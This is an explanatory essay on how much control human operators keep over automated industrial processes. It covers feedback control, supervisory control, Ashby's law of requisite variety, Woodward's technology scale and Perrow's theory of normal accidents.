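# Human oversight of automated and learned systems: how much control operators retain

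## What operators control and what makes a process uncertain

In an automated oil refinery, power station or dairy, controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows close to chosen values. Operators watch the process, change those values when conditions call for it, and step in when something goes wrong. Engineers, psychologists and sociologists have asked since the middle of the twentieth century how much control operators keep over the process. The question has returned because some companies now replace the older controllers with learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error instead of from written rules.

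### A single control loop

The smallest unit of automatic control is the feedback loop. The US Department of Energy's *Instrumentation and Control Module 7 Process Controls*, a training handbook for nuclear facilities, explains it with a water tank. A sensor measures the level in the tank and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares this value with the set point, the level an operator wants, then computes how far the supply valve should open and moves the valve. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. The operator chooses the set point but is not part of the loop. A pump that feeds chemicals at a speed set by hand has no feedback loop, so if the water chemistry changes, it keeps the old rate until someone changes the setting.

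What gives the loop its purpose is the disturbance, a change that pushes the process away from its set point. In the definition that NIST's *Control Loop* gives, disturbances change the process, the sensor signals change with it, and the controller answers with new commands to the valves and motors. One of the commonest controllers computes its command u from the error e, the set point minus the measured value:

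u = k₁·e + k₂·(sum of e over time) + k₃·(rate of change of e)

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the web companion to Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback, explains what each term in a PID controller does. The proportional term counteracts the error but cannot remove it alone. The integral term sums the error over time and keeps growing until the error is gone, while the derivative term uses the error's rate of change to anticipate future error. The formula doesn't depend on the cause of the error, so feedback can handle changes that nobody foresaw. However, a badly adjusted loop can become unstable, and feedback can introduce sensor noise into the process.

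Another drawback of good regulation is that it hides disturbances from an operator who watches only the regulated quantity. Suppose a tank drains at 10 litres a minute and its supply valve, half open, lets in the same amount. A leak of 2 litres a minute begins. The level dips, the controller opens the valve to 60 per cent, and the level returns to the set point. An operator who looks only at the level sees nothing wrong, because the leak now shows in the valve's position instead. Once the leak reaches 10 litres a minute, the valve is fully open and any further loss makes the level fall. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, illustrated the principle with two water baths. The better bath is the one whose temperature record gives no clue to the heat or cold that reached it.

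The Department of Energy leaves responsibility for the plant with the operators. They check the controllers periodically, and if one fails, they must be able to run the process by hand.

### Supervisory control

A refinery has hundreds of interacting variables, too many for anyone to adjust by hand. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, uses a blast furnace to show how operators and automation usually divide the work. The operator sets a target temperature (the outer loop), and automatic feedback supplies the energy the furnace needs to reach it (the inner loop). The operator then watches the result and adjusts the target as required.

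Engineers call this supervisory control, by analogy with a supervisor who gives staff general directions and receives summaries in return. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives it a strict and a broad definition. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop through sensors and actuators. In the broad sense, the computer need only process data for display or turn a person's command into detailed actions, even if it gets no feedback on the results. The operator may be unable to tell which arrangement is in use, since everything passes through the computer in both cases.

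Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. They count moving a set point while the automation continues as monitoring and reserve "intervening" for breaking into the loop to stop a task, handle an emergency manually or make repairs. In ordinary usage, an intervention is any action by a person that corrects, overrides, stops or takes over an automated process, even one as simple as a lift operator pressing the button to reopen the doors for an approaching passenger. Sheridan, writing for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), lists diagnosing problems as a separate step before intervention, and in a chemical plant diagnosis is often the hard step.

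Operators intervene infrequently. Müller and Oehm (2019), in *Process industries versus discrete processing*, cite an average of five to six operator actions an hour in continuous plants, each lasting one to four minutes, for a total of 5 to 24 minutes. Operators spend much of the remaining time deciding what to look at. At the change of shift, they write down the values that might cause trouble. They also estimate when a filter will need cleaning from the pressure difference across it, so they need not wait for the alarm. They have to choose what to watch because they cannot follow everything. According to Kluge, some control systems have a thousand detailed displays, but an operator sees only three or four screens at a time.

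### Where process uncertainty comes from

A plant's settings do not fully determine its results, so supervising it takes more than timing its steps. Process uncertainty is the extent to which the course and results of a process cannot be predicted from its settings. A deviation is a departure from the intended state that someone or something must correct. The University of Sheffield's *Introduction to feedback* describes uncertainty as the things we do not know or cannot measure, model or predict. These categories overlap in a real plant, so it is easier to sort uncertainties by where they arise.

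Raw materials vary. Kluge notes that crude oils from different fields differ in sulphur content and in their proportions of naphtha and fuel oil, and that in parts of the chemical industry the yield remains uncertain until the process has started. A change in moisture or acidity can force a change of recipe. Equipment also varies, but more slowly. Filters clog, metal corrodes and wax builds up in valves, so the same valve opening may give less flow in March than in January. Operators in the control room notice the wax only when the valve stops working properly, but a colleague walking through the plant can see it accumulate.

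Other influences are not measured directly. Sensors for temperature, pressure, flow and level are affordable, but operators or computers usually have to infer the exact composition of a product or the rate at which heat passes through a wall. Some influences have no sensor because nobody anticipated them. Müller and Oehm describe trays of yoghurt that kept falling off a conveyor belt because of dust the trays themselves had shed.

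A control action may produce no visible response for seconds or minutes, and a petrochemical plant can need hours or days to start up. If an operator sees no effect and acts again, both corrections may take effect together. Operators usually cannot pause a chemical reaction while they think, though they can pause a packaging line.

Some industrial processes are also uncertain because even their designers don't fully understand the physics and chemistry involved. The parts of these systems are connected, so a change in one can have unexpected effects on another. For example, the temperature at the end of one batch can alter the behaviour of the next. A severe failure in a nuclear power station can leave operators knowing less about the process even though they are receiving more signals than ever. Kluge, citing Wickens and Hollands, reports that such a failure can change the state of 500 alarm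 indicators in the first minute and more than 800 within two minutes.

Measurement removes only part of this. Once a laboratory has tested the sulphur in a shipment of crude, the sulphur is a known input for which operators can prepare. A reaction that nobody can model stays uncertain however many thermometers surround it. (Opacity, the condition in which people cannot tell from inspection why a system produced a given output, is a further difficulty that learned controllers bring with them.)

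### The cavitating pump

Müller and Oehm describe a case involving several of these difficulties. A pump in a process plant makes an unusual noise, and the operators consider several explanations, including cavitation. When liquid passes through a narrow place, its pressure can drop below its vapour pressure, the threshold at which it turns to gas. Bubbles form, and when the pressure rises again they implode against the surface of the pump. To stop this, operators have to bring the pressure back above the threshold, which they can do in at least three ways.

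Operators can raise the level in the reactor upstream. The extra liquid adds pressure at the pump, about a tenth of a bar for each metre if the liquid is as dense as water, but this works only if the reactor still has room. They can slow the pump, which reduces the liquid's speed and so raises its pressure, but this also reduces output. Or they can change the ratio of the inflows to lower the mixture's vapour pressure, at the risk of ruining the product. None of these is always best. If the reactor holds a sensitive chemical, operators may well slow production rather than change the mixture. If a customer needs an order urgently, they may give output more weight.

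Operators confirm that the noise comes from cavitation by applying the remedy, which is to raise the pressure, and listening for the noise to stop. If they guessed wrong, they have treated a fault they did not have. An earlier correction may also have caused the cavitation. If someone added solvent to thin a mixture that had become too viscous, the solvent may have raised the vapour pressure and set off cavitation downstream.

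An engineer could partly write the choice into a program, since the level in the reactor and the type of product are both on record. But the program would also need data on how urgent the order is, what a spoiled batch would cost this week, and what the pump sounds like. Sheridan and Hennessy reported the belief of their day that human supervisors were far better than any computer at optimising in non-routine circumstances. One reason they gave was that engineers could not put the criteria into numbers. The comparison with computers dates from 1984 and needs to be repeated for newer systems, but the point about the criteria is less dated.

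### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the authority to change or stop a process, whether or not the person who holds it could use it well. Effective control is the ability to change the outcome for the better, and it requires authority, information, means, skill and time. To fix the noisy pump, an operator needs all five: permission to slow production, knowledge of how full the reactor is and what is in it, a pump with adjustable speed or a valve within reach, an understanding of how level, speed and mixture affect the pressure, and enough time to act before the bubbles damage the metal.

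To a degree, one of these can substitute for another. An experienced operator needs fewer readings, and a clear display saves time. But operators need at least some of each. A switch between automatic and manual control is a standard part of the control stations in the Department of Energy handbook. It lets an operator take over, but it does not provide the knowledge of what to do next or the time to do it. An operator can also have more of one element and less of another. Kluge observes that operators carry more responsibility at night because fewer engineers are on site, so they have more authority but less access to advice.

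"For the better" is also ambiguous, because in an abnormal situation operators have to keep the plant safe, avoid needless losses and find the fault, and these aims conflict. Taking the plant off line protects people, but the company loses production during the stoppage and the restart. If a company authorises its operators to shut down but praises and pays them only for output, it weakens their control without changing the rules.

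### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby modeled regulation as a game and proved a limit on what an operator could achieve in the best case. One player, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome occurs twice in the same column, so if the regulator always made the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. A regulator with c responses can therefore steer at most c disturbances to any one outcome, and with r disturbances, at least r/c different outcomes must remain.

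The same limit holds for uncertainty, which information theory measures as entropy, H, in bits. A set of n equally likely cases has an entropy of log₂ n. Write D for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses and E for the outcomes:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

The uncertainty left in the outcome is at least the uncertainty in the disturbances minus the uncertainty in the responses, a limit known as the law of requisite variety.

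If a process has eight equally likely disturbances (3 bits) and the operator has four responses (at most 2 bits), at least 1 bit of uncertainty remains, as much as in a coin toss. For example, the level in a tank might rise by any whole number of centimetres from 0 to 7, each equally likely, while the operator can lower it by 0, 1, 2 or 3. The operator can cancel any rise up to 3 and reduce any larger rise to exactly 4. The final rise is then either 0 or 4, each half the time, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty that no choice among the four responses can reduce.

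Most operators would instead lower the level by the full 3 centimetres whenever it rises by 4 or more, and they would be right. The level then ends at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The average error drops from 2 centimetres to 1.25, although the entropy of the outcome rises from 1 bit to 2. Ashby's law limits how predictable the result can be, which is different from how harmful it is. If the tank tolerates 4 centimetres, the leftover bit of entropy does no harm.

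The fuller version of the formula, H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R), accounts for the operator's information. The added term, H(R|D), is the uncertainty that remains in the response once the disturbance is known, or the arbitrary part of what the operator does. Extra buttons therefore help only if the operator can tell which one to press. If the display can distinguish only two groups of four disturbances, an operator who makes one fixed response to each group brings 1 bit of variety to the task, and at least 2 bits of uncertainty remain in the outcome. Guessing between two buttons within each group adds 1 bit to both H(R) and H(R|D), so the minimum stays at 2 bits.

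Designers can also reduce the variety of disturbances before anyone acts. If a buffer tank makes the disturbances equivalent in pairs, so that each response gives the same outcome for both disturbances in a pair, the limit falls by another bit, to 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. Ashby compares this passive protection to a tortoise's shell, and active regulation to a fencer who wears no armour and relies on parrying.

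Ashby's law follows from counting, so no new device can overturn it. For the same reason, nobody can use it to predict anything about a plant until they have identified the plant's disturbances, responses and outcomes, and Ashby's condition on the columns may not hold for that plant. Having enough responses does not guarantee a good outcome either, because all of them may lead to undesirable ones.

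### Counting the operators' share

In a plant with automatic controllers, the controllers respond to common disturbances and operators handle the rest. Whether this leaves operators with more or less control depends on whether one counts the events they handle or weighs their consequences. A simple count can mislead badly, because non-routine situations can be expensive. Kluge cites an estimate from Bullemer and Laberge that they reduce the petrochemical industry's capacity by 3 to 8 per cent, which costs about 10 billion dollars a year.

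The following invented tally shows one month's deviations in a plant before and after its owners install a new control system and link the production units more closely. Each sum is the loss that would follow if nobody corrected the deviation.

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small deviations, €1,000 each | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Small deviations that controllers handle | 600 | 970 |
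| Small deviations that operators handle | 400 | 30 |
| Large deviations, all left to operators | 2, at €100,000 each | 4, at €500,000 each |
| Operators' share by number | 402 of 1,002 (40%) | 34 of 1,004 (3%) |
| Operators' share by consequence | €0.60m of €1.20m (50%) | €2.03m of €3.00m (68%) |

Operators now control very little of the process when deviations are counted by number, but more than before when they are weighted by consequence. The share by consequence rises because the linked units fail together and their failures cost more. If there had still been only two large deviations, with €100,000 at stake in each, automation would have reduced this share too, to 19 per cent. The rise is plausible. Kluge, following Hollnagel and Woods, describes how companies use new technology to run plants closer to their limits, which makes the plants more complex and gives them more ways to malfunction.

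Both shares include every deviation that reaches the operators, whether or not they correct it. Suppose that after the change they correct all 30 small deviations but only one of the four large ones, because the other three develop too fast. They have then prevented €0.53 million of a possible €3 million in losses, or 18 per cent. A manager who looked at the 3 per cent might cut the shift, and one who looked at the 68 per cent might send it for more training. A manager who looked at the 18 per cent would instead investigate why the operators could not correct three of the large deviations in time.

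## Woodward's scale: unit, mass and process production

A tally of this kind compares a plant with its own past, but comparing a tailor's workshop, a car factory and an oil refinery requires a common scale. Joan Woodward, a British industrial sociologist, developed an influential one in the 1950s. Garrity (2026), in *Joan Woodward*, credits her with founding contingency theory, the view that no single form of organisation suits every firm. Woodward held that the right form depended above all on how the firm produced its goods.

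### The South Essex survey

Woodward did her research at South East Essex Technical College, in a unit that opened in 1953 and was partly funded by the Marshall Plan. Ford's assembly plant at Dagenham dominated the district, but Sewell and Phillips (2010), in *Joan Woodward and the study of organizations*, note that the area also had a wide range of small and medium-sized workshops. Her team chose firms by area rather than by industry. According to Mintzberg (1979), in *The Structuring of Organizations*, they studied around 100 firms, about half of the manufacturers in the area, and spent between half a day and a week in each. The smallest firm had about 100 employees. The team recorded how many people reported to each manager, how far formal rules governed the work, and how well the firm was doing commercially.

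Woodward wanted to check a claim by some management theorists of the 1940s and 1950s that particular forms of organisation lead to commercial success. According to Dawson (1992), in *Technology*, the firms she studied varied in both structure and success, and she could make sense of the variation only after she grouped them by how they made things. Her 1958 report, *Management and Technology*, used ten categories of production, and her 1965 book, *Industrial Organization*, used eleven, including two mixtures.

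| Group | Kinds of production |
|---|---|
| Unit and small batch | Simple units to a customer's order, such as made-to-measure suits; technically complex units, such as prototypes; large equipment built in stages, such as radio transmitting stations; small batches to order |
| Large batch and mass | Components in large batches; large batches on an assembly line; mass production |
| Process | Chemicals made intermittently in a multi-purpose plant; liquids, gases and crystalline substances made continuously |
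| Combined | Standard components made in large batches and then assembled in various ways; crystalline substances made by a process and then prepared for sale by standard methods |

Woodward ordered the three main groups from unit through mass to process production, which is roughly the order in which industry developed them. It isn't an order of size, since some unit producers had many employees and some process producers had few.

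### What technical complexity means

Woodward called her ordering a scale of technical complexity, which she defined in 1958 as "the extent to which the production process is controllable and its results predictable" (quoted in van Niekerk, 1979, *Organization Theory*). The name is misleading because most people expect a complex process to be hard to predict, whereas high technical complexity on Woodward's scale means low process uncertainty, at least while the plant is running normally. She ranked a chemical plant above even the most modern mass-production engineering shop because the chemical plant's managers knew better what limited their output and could set a target and keep to it.

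Teaching materials sometimes define technical complexity more simply. UNC's *SOCI110 Module 6*, a set of course notes, equates it with how far a firm has mechanised its manufacturing. The two often rise together, but not always, as three factories that Reeves and Turner compared in 1972 illustrate. Dawson describes two of them as close to chaotic. Both worked in batches, Hollington making large electronic equipment and Rose Engineering making precise hydraulic equipment. Parts kept running short, departments had conflicting information about each order's progress, and staff spent much of their energy chasing whichever order was currently the most important. Even nine jobs on three machines can be scheduled in millions of ways. The third factory, which made men's suits, was much calmer. Its results were predictable because its managers knew how many suits it could make and how many they needed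 each week. Even with faster machines, Hollington's staff would not have known which order to finish next.

Mintzberg notes that steel companies count as process producers but need large workforces and are organised much like mass producers. He concludes that Woodward's findings about process production are really about automated production.

Other reviewers disputed the label. R. G. Hunt pointed out that unit production can be as complex as process production. William Starbuck thought the scale measured smoothness, from the stops and starts of a job shop to the continuous flow of a refinery, and Mintzberg reports that most later reviewers agreed with him. Mintzberg splits the scale into regulation, the extent to which the equipment dictates the operators' work, and sophistication, how difficult the equipment is to understand. A surgeon's scalpel is low on both, although surgery takes years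 to learn. An automated refinery is usually high on both, but its control panel may be simple to use. The people who design and maintain the refinery's equipment have to understand it, and so do operators when the panel no longer gives them enough information.

### Spans, levels and skill

Several of Woodward's measures rose or fell steadily from unit to mass to process production. Others peaked or dipped at mass production, so on those measures unit and process producers resembled each other more than either resembled mass producers.

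| Average or count | Unit | Mass | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reporting to the chief executive | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Non-managers for each manager | 23 | 16 | 8 |
| Firms with a management committee or executive board | 3 of 24 | 10 of 31 | 20 of 25 |
| Workers for each first-line supervisor | 23 | 48 | 13 |

The median number of levels of authority also rose steadily, from three in unit production. The proportion of graduates among production supervisors rose too, while labour costs fell.

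The last row of the table, the best-known result, gives the span of control of first-line supervisors, meaning the number of workers who report to each one. At these averages, a workforce of 240 would have about ten supervisors in unit production, five in mass production and 18 in process production. Mass producers had the largest spans and the smallest proportion of skilled workers. They also had what the sociologists Burns and Stalker called a mechanistic structure, with fixed duties, written communication and a clear chain of command. Unit and process producers tended to be organic, with looser duties and more matters settled by talking.

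Span of control measures how many people a supervisor has authority over. It doesn't measure anyone's control over the product or the machinery. A supervisor with 13 subordinates might watch them closely or leave them to run the plant, so we have to look at how the firms operated to learn who controlled the work.

### Who controls the work

In unit production, skilled workers and their immediate supervisors control most of the work. Each order differs from the last, so nobody can specify the full procedure in advance. Firms buy simple machines that suit many jobs, and the workers must know how to adapt them. Woodward found that supervisors and managers in these firms were on average about ten years older than those elsewhere, and that they relied on long practical experience.

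Mass producers move many of these decisions from the shop floor to planning departments. Specialists there set the methods and schedules, which is one reason a supervisor can be responsible for 48 people. Workers keep little discretion, and sometimes lack the authority to keep the line stopped. Mintzberg quotes Studs Terkel's interview with a spot-welder in a car plant, who stopped the line to help a colleague with a head injury, but the foreman restarted it.

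Mintzberg and Robert Blauner interpreted process production differently. Mintzberg argued that engineers have built the rules into the machines. He gave the example of a giant oil refinery operated by six people, who only monitor it. In his view, the freedom that Woodward observed in process firms belonged mainly to designers, researchers and other specialists. Most of the skilled workers maintained the equipment, so we can infer little about the operators at the panel from the high proportion of skilled workers. Blauner, who compared American printing, textile, car and chemical firms in 1964, was more hopeful. He found more discretion and satisfaction in craft and process work than in mass production, and expected continuous processing to increase workers' control over their work.

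Woodward's figures are consistent with both accounts, which are partly about different kinds of control. An operator who no longer has to keep pace with a machine gains discretion over the working day, such as when to check a reading, whom to consult and when to walk round the plant. But that operator may have lost most of a craftsman's moment-to-moment influence over the product.

Woodward later tried to explain why the two ends of the scale were alike. With Tom Reeves, she sorted firms by two features of how managers planned and checked production. Control could be personal, with a boss who gave orders and followed progress, or impersonal, working through procedures and machines. It could also be integrated, with cost, quality and delivery handled together, or fragmented among departments. Dawson reports that, among the original firms, 75 per cent of the unit and small-batch producers had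 personal, integrated control, and 95 per cent of the process producers had impersonal, integrated control. The mass producers had no dominant type, but 35 per cent had fragmented personal control and 40 per cent had fragmented impersonal control.

This may explain why Woodward saw better relations at both ends of the scale. A worker in a small workshop answers to one person who balances speed against quality, and in an automated plant the control system does much of that balancing. In a batch factory, the worker can be caught between a production planner who demands speed and an inspector who demands a closer finish. Process operators were relieved of such conflicting orders, but personal control had given way to control by machinery.

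### Testing the curve

Later researchers often, but not always, found the same curve in supervisors' spans of control. William Zwerman repeated the survey with 55 firms around Minneapolis and St Paul and confirmed most of Woodward's results, but in his sample the type of production was unrelated to first-line supervisors' spans.

Collins and Hull (1986), in *Technology and Span of Control*, tried to explain the curve with data from 95 manufacturing firms in New Jersey. They first proposed that it was a by-product of how much tasks vary in each type of production, then added size, complexity and the automation of machinery based on the literature on supervision. In their data, size and task complexity accounted for the differences in span. Technology explained little, whether measured by Woodward's types or by how automatic the machines were.

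So a company that installs continuous-flow equipment should not expect its supervisors' groups to shrink for that reason alone. Technology may still affect group size indirectly. Suppose mass production allows engineers to divide work into simple tasks, and simple tasks allow one supervisor to manage 48 people. Technology would then be a cause of the wide span, but a comparison of firms with equally complex tasks would show almost no effect, because it holds constant the step through which technology works. If the tasks are simple for some unrelated reason, technology does not cause the wide span. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to follow firms through a change of equipment.

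A group at what became Aston University in Birmingham made a broader challenge, using data on 52 organisations with more than 250 employees each, including vehicle makers, shops and a public water department. The group scored each organisation's technology on how automated the work was, how adaptable the equipment was to other purposes, and how precisely people could evaluate the results, then combined these measures into one score. Using this score, Hickson, Pugh and Pheysey (1969) mostly found that technology was not strongly related to structure in general. An organisation's size was a much better guide to how far it relied on specialists, standard procedures and paperwork, even among the 31 manufacturers in the sample. The group found moderate correlations when it used a scale based on Woodward's categories, but they became negligible once the researchers took size into account.

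Child and Mansfield then used the same measures to study 83 British organisations and got similar results. They concluded that the two studies together appeared to totally refute any claim that technology is the single major correlate of structure. Van Niekerk also considers the "technological imperative", the idea that technology requires a particular structure, firmly refuted.

Hickson and colleagues found exceptions to their general result. Technology was related to some simple counts of jobs, such as the number of subordinates per supervisor and the share of staff in inspection. They inferred that it affects only the parts of an organisation that the flow of work touches directly. Those parts make up nearly all of a small firm, but in a large one specialist departments and formal paperwork separate most managers from the machines. This could explain part of the disagreement with Woodward,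 whose sample included firms too small for the Aston study. It also limits what the general Aston result can show about operators, because they work next to the process in a firm of any size and so belong to the part of the organisation where the Aston group did find an effect.

Defenders of Woodward also questioned the statistics. Howard Aldrich reanalysed the Aston data in 1972 and argued that firms choose a technology first, and that the technology shapes their structure, which in turn shapes how many people they employ. Pugh and Hickson replied that this sequence was likely in some instances, but that data collected at one time could not establish any causal order. They were right, and the same objection applies to the claim that size causes structure.

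Blau and colleagues found in 1976 that their result depended on how they treated Woodward's scale. When they used it as a single straight line, the evidence favoured size over technology. When they compared unit, mass and process production as separate types, they found her general pattern impressively consistent, whatever the size of the firm. A straight line also fits Woodward's own figures poorly. If the three types are scored 1, 2 and 3, with average spans of 23, 48 and 13, the mean is 28 and the squared distances from it add up to 25 + 400 + 225 = 650. The best straight line falls by five workers at each step and accounts for 50 of the 650, or about 8 per cent. Anyone who looked only for a straight line would conclude that production type hardly mattered, even though one average is almost four times another. However, Hickson and colleagues had also tested for curves, so a missed curve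 cannot account for all of their result.

### Does technology dictate organisation?

Even a strong correlation would not show that firms have no choice. Dawson objects to treating technology as an outside force, because people with particular interests select it and decide how to use it. She cites David Noble's history of American machine tools. Engineers could have developed machines that recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back. Instead they developed numerically controlled machines, which depended largely on specialist programmers. Noble argues that managers preferred these because they took control away from the machinists. If Noble is right, the choice of machine was partly a choice about who would control the work, so the technology alone did not determine it.

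Gallie tested the point more directly in the 1970s by comparing four BP refineries, two in France and two in England, with one older and one more advanced plant in each country. He found that advanced automation was compatible with very different levels of social integration, power structures and kinds of trade unionism, though the two advanced refineries should have been alike if technology settled how managers and workers dealt with each other. He attributed the differences to each country's wider culture and institutions, and gave the technology itself very little weight.

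Woodward wrote that in large-batch and mass production, technology set limits within which managers could shape the organisation, and that top management's policy determined part of what technology left open. Her evidence on success also depends on firms having some choice of structure. The more successful firms tended to have structures close to the median for their type of production, and those that departed from the median, which they could not have done if technology dictated structure, did worse financially. According to UNC, Woodward's interviews showed that managers were only dimly aware of how technology constrained their organisation and typically could not explain why it had the spans of control it did.

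Orlikowski (2010), in *Technology and organization*, goes further, crediting this work with helping to counter technological determinism, the view that technology is an independent force with the same effects everywhere. This is a fair defence of Woodward's general position, but it doesn't fully answer Gallie, because Woodward's remark about limits concerned the middle of the scale, where she saw the most room for choice. Refineries are at the end of the scale, where the link between technology and organisation looked tightest.

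Both could nevertheless be right, because they measured different things. All four refineries could have had 13 workers per supervisor and still differed in what they let those workers decide. Experiments with work design, such as the Tavistock Institute's in British coal mines, give more direct evidence of workers' discretion than any count of supervisors.

### Normal running and rare faults

Woodward's scale is also limited in practice because it gives a whole firm one position, and few firms do only one kind of work. Dawson's example is British Rail, which overhauled preserved steam locomotives one at a time, built prototype power cars in small batches and made main-line coaches in large ones. In an artificial-fibre plant, the spinning is routine but the development staff trying to improve the yarn face high uncertainty, so an average of the two would describe neither job.

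Woodward's scale ranks production by how predictable it normally is, but R. G. Hunt's comparison of the three groups suggests that this ranking can mislead about the work people do. Hunt observed that unit producers handle only exceptions, because every order is new. Mass producers meet fewer exceptions, most of them less critical, and can handle many by routine. In process firms, where production is most predictable, machines do the regular work, so people again deal only with exceptions.

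Woodward's scale classifies plants by how they normally run, so it leaves out differences in how they fail. Two refineries might each meet their targets on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day one loses an hour's output and the other has a fire. Woodward would have put them in the same category, and rightly, given what she wanted to explain, but an operator needs different information, skill and time to deal with the fire. Charles Perrow came closer to capturing this difference by classifying work according to how often exceptions arise and how people search for a remedy.

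## Classifying work by exceptions, interactions and coupling

Perrow, an American sociologist, classified technologies twice, looking in 1967 at how people deal with unfamiliar cases and in 1984 at how small failures combine into large accidents. The schemes don't fit together as neatly as one might expect, and the second seems to contradict Woodward outright.

### Exceptions and the search for a remedy

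In 1967 Perrow defined technology as the work people do on raw materials. He classified it by how many exceptions, or unfamiliar cases, people meet and by how they search for a remedy. The search is analysable if logical steps lead to the answer, as when someone follows a manual or calculates a load, and unanalysable if it depends on experience, judgement or guesswork. The two features vary independently, which gives four types of technology.

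| Type | Exceptions | Search | Industrial example | Who has discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Few | Analysable | Bulk steel, screws and bolts | Neither group |
| Engineering | Many | Analysable | Heavy machinery | Technical staff |
| Craft | Few | Unanalysable | Speciality glass | Production supervisors |
| Nonroutine | Many | Unanalysable | Aerospace | Both groups |

The last column compares the technical staff who plan production with the supervisors who run it, so operators' discretion has to be inferred. Operators in a bolt factory have little discretion because a known procedure covers nearly every fault. At a heavy machinery maker, each order brings something new, but engineers can work out the answer at a desk and send it down as an instruction, so operators still have little. Glassmakers need more because nobody can write down everything they know about a melt. In aerospace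 work, operators and engineers have to find the answer together.

Engineering work brings a flow of new problems, but that alone does not give operators control. Control depends more on whether someone away from the machine can solve the problems. Woodward's scale obscures this because it groups tailors with builders of technically complex prototypes as unit producers.

In *Task Conceptions and Work Arrangements*, Scott, Dornbusch and colleagues raised two difficulties for all such schemes. First, one factory contains many technologies, so they proposed classifying tasks instead of whole organisations. Second, people disagree about what the technology is like. Those closest to a task tend to notice how much the material varies and how often the standard procedure fails, while administrators see a more uniform process. Each view suits the group that holds it, since variable work calls for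 worker discretion and uniform work calls for central rules. Scott and colleagues expected the more powerful group's view to decide how the work is organised. Their evidence came mainly from schools, but the number of exceptions recorded in a factory may also depend on who counts them.

The organisation theorist James Thompson, also writing in 1967, asked how complete people's knowledge of cause and effect is and how tasks depend on one another. In what he called long-linked technologies, such as assembly lines, each step depends on the one before it. Mediating technologies connect customers, as a bank connects savers and borrowers. In intensive technologies, people choose each action based on how the object has responded so far, as doctors do with a patient.

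### Interactions and coupling

Perrow developed his second scheme after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. His later *Accidents, Normal* summarises the argument of his 1984 book. Every part of a system can fail, so designers add alarms, buffers and spare equipment. Occasionally two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer or trainer foresaw, defeat these safeguards and baffle the operators. Perrow called this a system accident and distinguished it from the much more common kind, in which a component fails and people can follow the consequences. He called system accidents "normal" because they arise from the design of the system, even though they may be very rare.

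Interactions are linear if they follow an expected and visible sequence. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. Interactions are complex if parts affect each other in ways that people did not plan or cannot see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault can spread backwards as well as forwards. Other signs of complexity are equipment that serves two purposes at once, controls that affect each other, and instruments that measure the process only indirectly.

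Coupling describes how much slack a system has. In a tightly coupled system, the steps have a fixed order and cannot wait, and the only reserves are those the designers provided. In a loosely coupled one, people can delay a step, change the order or improvise a substitute. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, because engineers can understand why it failed but can't isolate the failure. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because staff can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Perrow classed most manufacturing as linear and loosely coupled, and chemical plants and nuclear power stations as complex and tightly coupled.

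*Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, also gives a combinatorial reason why analysts miss system accidents. A standard method of risk analysis takes one component at a time and lists the ways it can fail. With 1,000 components and one kind of failure each, analysts have 1,000 cases to consider, but there are 499,500 possible pairs of failures and more than 166 million sets of three. Analysts can dismiss most of these combinations in a linear system, because the parts involved don't affect each other, but in a complex system they may not know which ones to dismiss.

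An accident can happen without any part failing. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. As engineers expected, the spacecraft's legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a sign of touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

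### Central and local control

Perrow used his scheme to determine who should be in control. If a system is tightly coupled, disturbances spread quickly and people have to respond quickly and together. Only the people at the top of the organisation can see the state of the whole system, so they should make the decisions, if necessary in advance through procedures and drills. If a system is complex, the people closest to the process are best placed to make sense of an unexpected interaction, and they need the freedom to act on what they find. A linear, loosely coupled system can be controlled centrally or locally. A chemical plant needs central control because it is tightly coupled and local control because it is complex, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide both.

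He found that risky systems usually leaned too far towards central control, which managers and designers tend to prefer. The alternative was to redesign them, which had drawbacks. Canada's CANDU reactors, for example, are reportedly safer and more forgiving than the American design, but far less efficient. He thought society should abandon a technology if the possible catastrophe was large enough and redesign was not feasible.

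Other researchers replied by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work but have long records of safety. Their best-known example is the aircraft carrier. SINTEF cites La Porte and Consolini's figures of more than 10,000 landings without an accident in a typical six-month deployment, and one contact between aircraft for about every 7,000 moves on deck, or roughly one every 12 days at 600 moves a day. The crew normally follows the chain of command, but when the pace rises, authority passes informally to whoever knows most about the problem, and sailors instruct each other regardless of rank. Karl Weick argued that a shared culture can replace some central control, because people who have absorbed the same priorities from training and one another's stories can act separately but consistently.

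This is a good reply to the claim that an organisation cannot be both centralised and decentralised, since an organisation can switch between the two, or centralise some decisions and leave others to the crew. But it is weaker evidence about chemical plants, because the organisations in these studies may not have been complex and tightly coupled. Leveson and colleagues note that air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and Consolini also described crews who knew almost everything technical about their work, while complex plants are difficult because nobody has that knowledge.

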